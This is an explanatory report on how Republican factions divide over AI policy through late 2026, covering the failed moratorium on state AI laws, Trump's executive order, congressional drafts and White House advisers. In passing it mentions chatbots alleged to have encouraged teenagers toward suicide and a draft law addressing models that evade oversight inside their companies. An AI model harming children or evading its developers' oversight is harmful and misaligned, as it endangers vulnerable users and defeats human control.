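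Conservatives who also want to beat China can answer the tech right better than the safety donors can. Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes AI for children, chairs the Alliance for a Better Future, a family-policy coalition. He said that "We cannot beat China by copying China’s values," in a statement carried by Content Engine's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*. On this view, the race isn't worth winning if the country sacrifices its children and communities to do it. Populists also doubt that everything the companies ask for would help. On The Blaze, the commentator Daniel Horowitz disputed that excelling at AI requires taking over so much land for data centers.

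Libertarians reach many of the same conclusions as the tech right without relying on the race with China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for "permissionless innovation," the principle that people should be free to try new technologies by default. Supporters argue that regulators can't foresee most uses of a new technology, so rules written in advance will block good uses along with bad ones, and that courts and existing laws can deal with fraud and injury when they occur.

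The same reasoning supports uniform federal rules. A chatbot is much the same in Texas as in New York. If each state regulates it differently, the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for everyone, and small companies will struggle to pay for lawyers in all fifty states.

Libertarians disagree with some of the tech right when the government intervenes to help the industry. Government ownership of shares in AI companies is hard to reconcile with a free market, but The American Conservative reports that both the techno-optimists and the skeptics include people who want it.

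Family conservatives object that acting after an injury is too late for a child. Estes calls the other side "free-market extremists." Several families have sued Character.AI, a chatbot company that Andreessen backed, alleging that its product contributed to their teenagers' suicides. Some Republicans in Congress want to make platforms liable for harm to children, while others prefer transparency and parental controls, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

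States' rights conservatives have a practical objection to a uniform national AI policy. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Transformer that the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would undo a child-protection law that Texas had just passed. The legislature wouldn't meet again for two years, so it couldn't have responded quickly. A federal standard that protected children at least as well would resolve her objection, but the moratorium didn't include one.

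### Populists and family conservatives

Hawley, a senator from Missouri, gives the fullest version of the populist case. According to UnHerd (2025), he warned the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 of "a new kind of caste system," in which machines replace truckers, cashiers and entry-level professionals while the machines' owners grow richer and more powerful. Bannon calls this "technofeudalism."

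Populists base this argument on the factory closures of the 1980s to the 2000s. Politicians promised that trade would make the country richer, but many towns lost their main employer. Populists fear that AI will do the same thing faster. They also think that workers who lose their bargaining power will lose political power too, and won't be able to demand a share of the gains later, so they want limits on AI before that happens.

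Hawley finds a precedent in the campaign for the eight-hour day. In First Things' *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, he says that mill owners took it for an economic demand, when the workers were making a religious claim that a man isn't a machine and that his time belongs to God before it belongs to his employer. He made a similar appeal to his party at a gala of the think tank American Compass, hours after Trump signed the voluntary testing order in June 2026. Republicans could be "the party of the boardroom" or "the party of the covenant," he said, according to *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, a release from his office. American Compass noted that senior administration officials were in the audience.

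Hawley also took the message to a closed Teamsters convention that month, where he attacked Amazon and other AI giants and promoted his Faster Labor Contracts Act, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

Not everyone on the right expects AI to hurt Republican voters most. Charlie Kirk, the conservative youth organizer, argued in May 2025 that AI would first take the jobs of white-collar workers, who increasingly vote Democratic, and would probably spare people who work with their hands. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) quotes him predicting a "gigantic economic earthquake" for college-educated Democrats. If Kirk was right, Hawley's warning to truckers is premature. But Republicans could still be hurt, because laid-off professionals would spend less in the shops and restaurants where other people work, and many Republicans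 have children who want office jobs.

Bannon thinks fear of AI is already hurting Trump among young adults. Their approval of him had fallen 42 points in a year, according to polling Mitchell cited in January 2026. Fear of AI may have contributed, but the figure doesn't distinguish its effect from that of young people's other complaints about the administration.

The tech right's main objection to the populists is that restricting AI in the United States won't stop other countries from developing it. American workers could lose their jobs to foreign AI anyway, and the country would have less money and military power to respond. The populists haven't fully answered this. Bannon wants to cut China off from American technology, which could slow Chinese companies but wouldn't stop them from improving their own models. The American Conservative also faults the skeptics for lacking a clear positive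 vision.

Religious and family conservatives share many of the populists' enemies but start from a different concern. Michael Toscano, who directs the technology initiative at the Institute for Family Studies, told Mitchell that large technology companies treat AI as fragile and in need of protection, while he sees family life and children's well-being that way. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, traced the dispute to differing beliefs about human nature, since someone who thinks people are entirely material and programmable will have a different idea of a good life from someone who believes they have souls.

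These conservatives tend to want specific protections rather than a slower industry. Toscano proposed a government working group on technology and the family, and a council where religious Americans could raise concerns with Trump's science adviser. The Alliance for a Better Future, which launched in March 2026, calls itself "pro-innovation" as well as "pro-family." According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Pro-family coalition launches to shield children from AI dangers* (2026), the alliance brings together nine groups, including Toscano's institute and Heritage, and wants laws against sexually explicit material for minors, chatbots that groom children and systems that coach them toward suicide.

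Few specialists are behind this. Brad Littlejohn, who advises the alliance, says conservative AI policy was almost nonexistent until recently and now has room for "at least a couple dozen" people. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, he recalls that many of them first gathered in a group chat in the summer of 2025 to fight the state-law moratorium.

The Daily Signal reported a poll in which 77 percent of voters preferred a candidate who would protect minors to one who wanted no restrictions on AI. That was an easy choice, because hardly any politician campaigns for no restrictions. The poll didn't measure whether voters would accept the burdens of a particular law, such as having to prove their age. The same article reported that the White House had tried at least twice to block state child-safety bills, in Utah and Florida. A White House official pointed instead to programs that teach children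 to use AI responsibly.

### China hawks

China hawks agree with the tech right that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, and many are friendly to American AI companies. They believe that advanced AI will strengthen the army and economy of any country that has it, and that any American technology reaching China therefore narrows the lead. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two conservative think tanks, oppose selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, while Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, support it.

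Rivalry with China has usually made it easier for hawks and technologists to work together. Munis (2026), in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*, covered a March 2026 gathering of investors and politicians where Speaker Johnson gave the keynote. But hawks can also turn the argument about the race with China against the companies. If losing would be a disaster, it is odd for companies to use that risk to argue for freedom from regulation while selling China the equipment it needs to catch up.

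Hawks don't all agree about domestic rules. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, told Mitchell that companies should face transparency and accountability requirements, but not so many that the country loses to China. Hawley, who belongs to at least two wings, introduced a bill to ban American investment in Chinese AI and trade in AI technology with China.

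### The Dallas debate

On September 9, 2026, conservatives Joe Allen and Joe Lonsdale were debating AI in Dallas a few minutes before Trump spoke at the Republicans' midterm convention across town. Allen covers technology on Bannon's podcast, and Lonsdale co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes the event as a chance for the new right to argue about the issues dividing it.

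Allen adapted the right's case against immigration to AI, calling AI systems "algorithmic immigrants" that would take Americans' jobs and watch them at work. Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'* reports that he also compared data centers to mosques, saying that people wouldn't want either in their neighborhood because those inside want a different future. The comparison appealed to hostility toward Muslims and offered no evidence about AI.

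Allen had a better argument about responsibility. He said that a company's employees would face charges if they whispered to a child to kill himself or constantly monitored people's private lives. He thought describing AI as if it were a person might help to hold someone accountable. But it could also do the opposite, because calling the software an immigrant draws attention away from the people who own and run it.

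In Gizmodo's account, Lonsdale didn't address that weakness. He said he was "obsessed with civil liberties" and called the fear of AI and surveillance a "psyop from the left," or psychological manipulation campaign. Allen replied that the fear was much older, and cited *The Conversation*, a 1974 film about wiretapping.

According to Smith's headline, Allen won the debate. Gizmodo, whose writer wasn't in the room and plainly disliked what both men said, judged from the applause that the audience was evenly divided at first and favored Allen by the end. Applause from a few activists is weak evidence about Republican voters. Still, Lonsdale defended something close to Trump's own policy before a hard-right crowd and apparently couldn't win it over.

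### Is Humans First a grassroots group?

The populists' most visible group is Humans First, which organized the May letter to Trump. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She also helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she didn't take part in the attack. In Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, she said that AI companies had "built a moat around the White House" with their money but could not buy off the people.

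Critics call the group astroturf, meaning that rich backers created it to imitate a popular movement, and its origins give them considerable evidence. Allen says he began discussing the idea in the summer of 2025 with leaders of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Two people from the center incorporated the group in January 2026, and the center lent it money. The center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy by early 2024.

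Humans First was nonpartisan when it started. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes a March meeting in a New York church hall where Allen represented the MAGA side and one organizer had come from the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later Humans First became a conservative organization under Kremer, who said that left and right organize too differently to share a group. Allen preferred to work across party lines and quit.

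The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a "censorship vehicle" built by effective altruists. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, also advises Innovation Council Action, which promotes Trump's AI agenda, so he has an interest in discrediting Humans First. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien complained that Humans First used a left-wing network to set up its protests.

Kremer says that Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz, the donor behind Open Philanthropy, and that she doesn't know him. This may be true, but the group took a loan from the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from his foundation. In August she said that the group hadn't repaid the loan, and she wouldn't say how large it was. Transformer, which reported this, gets most of its funding from the same foundation and disclosed the connection.

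Humans First, a national group with donor backing, attached itself to an existing local campaign against a data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey. In July a Transformer reporter joined more than 30 people protesting there, including Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties. Those interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name, and Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, had only just learned who Kremer was.

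So the critics are right about where the organization came from, but they haven't shown that the anger it organizes is fake. In August, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'* (Parks, 2026) reported on a bus tour against data centers. The tour depends on finding more places like Kenilworth. The industry also tries to organize public support, but it has less existing support to draw on. Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to the super PAC Leading the Future, built most of a mailing list through paid advertisements and then presented it as evidence of "grassroots" support, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*.

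### Why AI strains the 2024 coalition

In 2024 these wings all opposed the Biden administration. Technology investors wanted less regulation and friendlier cryptocurrency policy. Working-class voters wanted a better economy, family conservatives wanted allies on social questions, and hawks wanted a hard line on China. Trump could promise something to each group, because the tax and crypto policies investors wanted rarely did churchgoers any obvious harm.

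The alliance had weaknesses even then. In the R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI*, Thierer said that some Republicans were still angry that technology executives had banned Trump from their platforms, and that a growing group of conservatives doubted the benefits of innovation altogether. AI made conflict between the two sides harder to avoid. Investors' data centers may raise voters' electricity bills, and investors' software may replace voters at work or talk to voters' children.

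Some Republicans have tried to appeal to both sides. In a July 2026 speech, Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania described how his town suffered when globalization came and the mills cut jobs, and said that people's fear of AI was "rooted in memory" (Senator McCormick's office, 2026). He wanted action on jobs, chatbots, corporate power and China's theft of American technology. Estes thinks a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn could unite everyone except technology donors, because it would combine a single federal rulebook with protections for children and creators. Blackburn says technology companies contact her "every single day" to object.

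Vice President JD Vance has less freedom than Hawley on AI policy. A former White House official told Politico that Vance is "handcuffed" because he can't criticize the administration's policy, while Hawley can attack AI for the next three years, according to AlterNet's *Trump’s MAGA successor 'handcuffed' by increasingly 'problematic' policy*. If both men want to succeed Trump, this difference gives Hawley a reason to keep the dispute going.

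In November 2026 Trump angered both hawks and populists by persuading Nvidia's board to bring back Huang as chief executive. Huang had stepped down over a reported affair with a woman whom US authorities accused of spying for China. Attorney General Todd Blanche implied that there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. *MAGA splinters further over Trump's Nvidia shocker* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Bannon asked whether Trump had in effect nationalized the company, and that three Republican senators called for tough oversight. MAGA leaders were also fighting over Israel, the war with Iran and the Epstein files.

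### Who has voters, money and offices?

The skeptical wings' views are closest to those of Republican voters. A 2025 Pew survey found that 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, almost the same share as among Democrats. In a May 2026 poll of Republican voters, 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block those that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, released that poll, so Pew's lower figure is the safer guide to general opinion. Estes estimates that the populist, family and national-security wings make up more than 80 percent of Trump's base, but that is one activist's guess. Supporting testing also doesn't make someone a populist or mean that AI will decide their vote.

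The tech right has far more money. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman and his wife put $75 million into Leading the Future, according to Gage. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash in August 2026. Innovation Council Action planned to spend at least $100 million that year, according to *New Political Group to Push Trump’s A.I. Agenda in Midterms* (Currier, 2026).

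Gage found no super PAC for the MAGA populists. The Alliance for a Better Future planned to spend at least eight figures, which would make family conservatives the best-funded skeptics. Gage counts the alliance as an ally of the tech right, but the group's chief executive said it would fight companies that wanted "regulatory and legal amnesty," according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026).

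The tech right has also had the advantage in the White House. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration presented its AI Action Plan in July 2025 at a live event co-hosted by Sacks's podcast. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser and former partner at Andreessen's firm, have since left their posts, but Sacks was still attending briefings on the testing order in May 2026.

Populists hold office mostly outside the federal executive branch. Hawley is in the Senate, and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas have argued that AI's rapid growth could weaken the party's populist appeal, according to the Daily Herald. China hawks have seats in Congress and well-established think tanks. Libertarians have think tanks but no large bloc of voters, so they depend on Republicans who already dislike regulation. Many of those Republicans are in the pro-business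 middle, and neither the tech right nor the populists can pass a law without them.

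## Why have Republicans been unable to agree on overriding state AI laws?

Most Republican leaders in Washington want one national AI policy instead of fifty state policies. They disagree about what it should contain and whether states should lose their powers before Congress has written a replacement for their laws. Between May 2025 and December 2026, supporters of overriding state laws tried a budget bill, the annual defense bill, an executive order and a bargain with Democrats. Each attempt faced opposition from someone who could block it, often a Republican.

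### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans first tried to block state AI laws in 2025, when they added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. The moratorium would also have halted more than 1,000 bills then before state legislatures, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). The House passed the package in May by 215 to 214. With that margin, a few unhappy Republicans could have forced the moratorium out, but Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said in June that she hadn't known about it and would have voted no if she had.

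The moratorium was harder to pass in the Senate because the package was a reconciliation bill, and the Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of such bills if they are mainly about something other than the budget. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* explains that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, got around this by making a "temporary pause" on state AI laws a condition of additional federal broadband money, rather than forbidding the laws outright. The additional money was $500 million, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the change.

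This solved the procedural problem but created a political one. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans who already valued their own states' AI rules now also had to worry about popular internet grants. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the danger went well beyond the new $500 million because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could use control of the wider broadband program to force states to accept the pause.

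The moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, and it had the support of White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*. But Trump never publicly endorsed it, although its advocates pushed him to, so a Republican senator could oppose it without obviously opposing the president.

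Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the senator who mattered most. Her state's ELVIS Act prohibits using AI to mimic musicians' voices without their consent, and she feared the moratorium would block it. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, including ones on children's safety. A state law would have lost its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

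Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee circulated a complaint from Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis that technology lobbyists had written in a "semi-truck sized" loophole. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that even Tennessee's ELVIS Act might not survive it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. It's hard to say whether they were right, because that would have depended on how officials and judges read "disproportionate." A rule that a company must get a singer's permission is a burden on a company that sells imitation voices. Cruz's side could reply that the burden is proportionate to the harm, but Blackburn would have had to rely on that argument to protect Tennessee's law.

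She pulled out of the deal within about a day. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*, she said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She then joined Cantwell to offer an amendment removing the moratorium. The amendment passed 99 to 1 early on July 1, during a 27-hour voting session.

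### What the 99 votes had in common

The moratorium had a chance of surviving, despite the final count. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed it, said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* also describes momentum behind the amended version before Blackburn withdrew her support.

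Then Cruz voted to strip his own provision. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, a vote to keep it would only have given future opponents an easy attack ad about children. Republican leaders also had a reason to drop it. The Senate passed the whole package 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, so losing one more senator over AI would have defeated it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill and had just announced his retirement, voted to keep the moratorium.

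Senators were voting only on whether to remove this text from this bill. Cantwell voted yes because she wanted stronger regulation. Republicans who liked their own states' laws also voted yes, as did those worried about broadband grants. So did Blackburn, although she was willing to override state laws eventually, and Cruz, although he wanted to override them immediately. These senators would have split several ways on whether a good federal law should replace the states' laws.

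Both sides found encouragement in the result. A senior Democratic aide told Axios that Congress now had to pass federal rules, because it couldn't stop the states from acting until it did. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working toward preemption. But Republicans who wanted preemption also had new reason to distrust each other. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) includes a warning that Blackburn's reversal had damaged trust within the Senate and with the House.

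### From the defense bill to an executive order

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November, Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered attaching it to the annual defense bill, and this time Trump publicly supported preemption.

Unlike the budget package, the defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could block it. Republicans who cared mainly about the military also had little reason to risk their bill for an unrelated fight. Hawley, DeSantis and Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders publicly objected, and there was still no agreed federal standard to replace the state laws. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the best place for preemption, and negotiators left it out.

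Trump instead signed an executive order on December 11. It directed the attorney general to create an AI litigation task force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify state laws it considered onerous. As far as the law allowed, states with such laws were to lose access to the part of their federal broadband money not needed for building networks. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

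Congress had passed no general AI law that could override state laws, so a federal task force's main options were to argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce or violated free speech. The commerce argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork rule that mostly affected farmers in other states. Free-speech claims may do better against laws that force companies to publish information, but the government would have to win against each law separately.

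The funding conditions are also open to legal challenge. Congress decides what states must do to receive federal money, and a president can't add a requirement that Congress didn't authorize. The states can point out that the Senate had considered a very similar condition on broadband money five months earlier and removed it. That doesn't settle the legal question, because courts are wary of reading much into provisions that fail, but it makes it harder for the administration to claim that Congress wanted the condition.

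The order could influence states even if it doesn't survive in court. A legislature that depends on federal grants might drop a bill because it can't be sure of winning a lawsuit, or doesn't want to wait years for a ruling.

Trump also made a concession to his critics on the right. The order directed Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law that would not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or states' own use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the proposed legislation, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law. That is part of why family conservatives weren't reassured.

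### Republican states resist

Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the Heritage Foundation had opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Many were defending laws their own party had passed. Texas is the most awkward case for Cruz. Governor Greg Abbott signed a broad AI law nine days before the Senate vote that bans, among other things, AI systems designed to encourage people to harm themselves. The Dallas Express reported that state senator Angela Paxton posted "WE DID IT" when the moratorium failed.

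DeSantis went further in December 2025, when he proposed an AI bill of rights for Florida. It would have given parents more control over children's use of chatbots, restricted the use of people's likenesses without permission, and given local governments more say over data centers. When Trump announced the coming order, DeSantis replied that an executive order can't preempt state legislation.

Republicans controlled both chambers of the Florida legislature, so Democrats couldn't have stopped Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill. The state Senate passed a version of it, but the House never voted on it during the regular session. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, agreed with Trump that AI policy belonged to the federal government. Florida Republicans were thus divided over the same question as Republicans in Congress.

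Utah's Republican legislature had already required businesses to tell customers, in some situations, that they were dealing with generative AI. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed a bill that went further by requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The White House told Utah lawmakers in a memo that the bill was unfixable, and it died in the state Senate.

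The Daily Signal reported that the White House tried to block child-safety bills in two states, Utah and Florida. Both bills failed, so in a narrow sense the pressure may have worked. Utah is the better evidence because the White House intervened against a particular bill that had been advancing. In Florida, Perez might well have blocked DeSantis's plan anyway.

The pressure was much less effective at producing uniform rules. The White House has the most influence over Republican legislators, who need Trump's goodwill. Democratic governors don't need it, and Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law within two weeks of Trump's order. The administration was therefore best placed to stop the conservative bills, while the Democratic states' safety laws, which bothered the industry more, went ahead.

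### Four arguments

Supporters of preemption usually argue first against a patchwork of 50 different state laws. The figure they cite most, more than 1,000 state bills, is misleading because most bills never become law. Reason, which is sympathetic to preemption, counted nearly 100 state AI laws that would remain in force after the Senate vote. Many cover specific subjects such as deepfakes, and companies that don't make the relevant product can ignore them.

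Even two large states could create a problem for AI companies by requiring different tests of the same model, since a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. The patchwork argument is therefore fairly good for rules about how companies build AI, but weaker for rules about how people use it, because businesses already deal with different state rules on insurance, medicine and consumer fraud.

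Competition with China supports a similarly limited kind of preemption. Lutnick called the moratorium imperative for national security, but he also praised it as a step toward stopping Democratic states from passing comprehensive AI laws. State laws that delay the best American models could plausibly help Chinese developers, but it's hard to see how a Tennessee law protecting singers' voices would do so. The original moratorium covered both kinds of law, so a senator could take the race with China seriously and still think the moratorium was much too broad.

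Few of the Republicans who defend state AI laws on states' rights grounds have consistently opposed federal preemption in principle. Blackburn said that states must be free to protect their citizens "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act." She objected to overriding state laws before Congress had passed federal protections. A stricter federalist might oppose even a good national law, because states would lose the ability to respond when the technology changes. A future deal could therefore satisfy Blackburn if it included the right federal law, but it would not satisfy a stricter federalist.

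Child safety has been the opponents' most effective argument, partly because few people want to argue against it. The 2025 compromise showed that a clause elsewhere in a bill can weaken an exemption for child-safety laws, so passing federal protections first would be more convincing than an exemption. In 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act and a chatbot bill that Cruz had helped amend, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. If Congress passed both, Blackburn's stated objection would be much weaker. The laws would also have to be strong enough that Texas and Tennessee didn't feel they had given up better ones.

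### What would states get in return?

The White House published its own legislative framework in March 2026, asking Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI and to stop states from regulating how companies develop models. States would keep their general laws on fraud and children's safety, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. The White House didn't want a new federal regulator. The framework was narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but it offered little to people who wanted federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for giving up state rules.

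Two bipartisan groups in Congress tried to offer more. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined two more members from each party in releasing a 269-page draft. In the Senate, Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune negotiated with Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
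| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | None |
| Cruz's version, June 2025 | The same, in states taking the new broadband money | None |
| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Fewer laws, for five years | None |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Public safety plans and fines for large frontier developers |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, with no published text | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |

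The House draft's main duties would apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers would have to explain publicly how they assess catastrophic risk, protect unreleased models from theft, and deal with the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

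Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. The draft would override outright a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position.

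Carson's worry is partly about the line between developing a model and using it, which is much less clear in practice than in theory. If a state banned chatbots from encouraging teenagers to kill themselves, that would be a rule about use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. Supporters can answer that the draft explicitly leaves laws on use alone, and that the preemption would expire after three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI still thought the draft was a bad trade, because a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts."

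The Senate talks went further on regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could stop the release of some models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have and fighting over who would run the safety tests.

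These offers made preemption more acceptable to some Democrats but were difficult for Republicans who wanted less regulation of any kind. In mid-September Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had enough support to move, and that Republican senators hadn't discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch. Tillis, the only senator to vote for the moratorium in 2025, rejected Trump's description of AI dangers as a hoax. But he wanted industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then put into law.

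Republicans who wanted firmer rules also had other options, such as a bill Hawley was promoting with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to have the Energy Department test advanced models. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties.

### After the midterms

Cruz canceled one committee session on the Senate bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In late September he and Klobuchar said their talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that any committee vote would now have to come in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

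The election then made delay more attractive to Democrats. They won both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*), so in January they will control which bills reach a vote. Democrats who disliked Cruz's terms in September have little reason to accept them in December. Republicans hold both chambers until January, but even if they all agree, they need at least seven Democratic votes to end a Senate filibuster. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws.

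Democrats won't be able to pass AI legislation on their own either. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote in a letter about the race for majority leader that they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. That would leave them four short of the 60 they need to end a filibuster. Chris Van Hollen, a candidate for majority leader, has promised to advance bills requiring independent evaluation of leading AI companies, but Trump could veto any of them.

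Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes the threat of a veto will push both parties toward light regulation. This might work, since Democrats want federal rules and Trump wants to get rid of state laws. But the veto is much more useful for stopping new federal rules than for getting preemption, because the state laws stay in force unless the two sides agree or a court strikes them down.

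## Who decides AI policy inside the Trump administration?

Trump could veto any AI bill the new Congress passes, so it matters whose advice he takes. His officials disagree about AI, and the job of coordinating them has passed from David Sacks, the AI adviser, to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and then to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The coordinator can choose who attends meetings and which drafts Trump sees, but can't overrule him.

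Some officials have power because Trump listens to them, and others because they run departments with legal authority over companies. Officials whose main asset is their technical staff have usually had the least power. Much of the reporting on these disputes relies on anonymous sources, who may want to promote an ally or hurt a rival.

### Sacks and Krishnan

Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan were the main architects of the administration's early AI policy. They wanted fast construction and adoption, chip sales to China and, from December 2025, lawsuits against state AI laws. Their opponents were mostly outside the White House, among populists, family conservatives and China hawks.

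Sacks couldn't issue a regulation or sue a state himself, so his influence depended on Trump's trust. He was a special government employee, a status that lets outside experts work for the government part-time and keep private business interests. It limited him to 130 days of service. He didn't serve them consecutively, so they lasted until March 2026, according to Mitchell's *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). He had to stay out of matters affecting his investments, but this rule was hard to apply because he invested in technology and advised on all of AI.

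After leaving the post, Sacks became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Mark Zuckerberg, Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also joined the council. Sacks lost less influence than might be expected, because his previous role was also purely advisory.

Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. That month, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* identified Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person carrying on the two men's work inside the White House. Baasch had helped them push for preemption in Congress.

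### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

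Bessent had no formal responsibility for testing AI. But banks are obvious targets for hackers, and an unnamed source told Axios that companies trusted him as "a sober actor." He took his worries to Wiles, who hadn't dealt with AI policy day to day. She was receptive and helped the administration start talking to Anthropic again.

The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* later described Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the eight months before her departure. This seems too simple given Axios' account from June, in which several officials were competing and the team was "taking shape on the fly." Both could be right if Wiles decided who would handle each problem but left the substance of policy to the departments.

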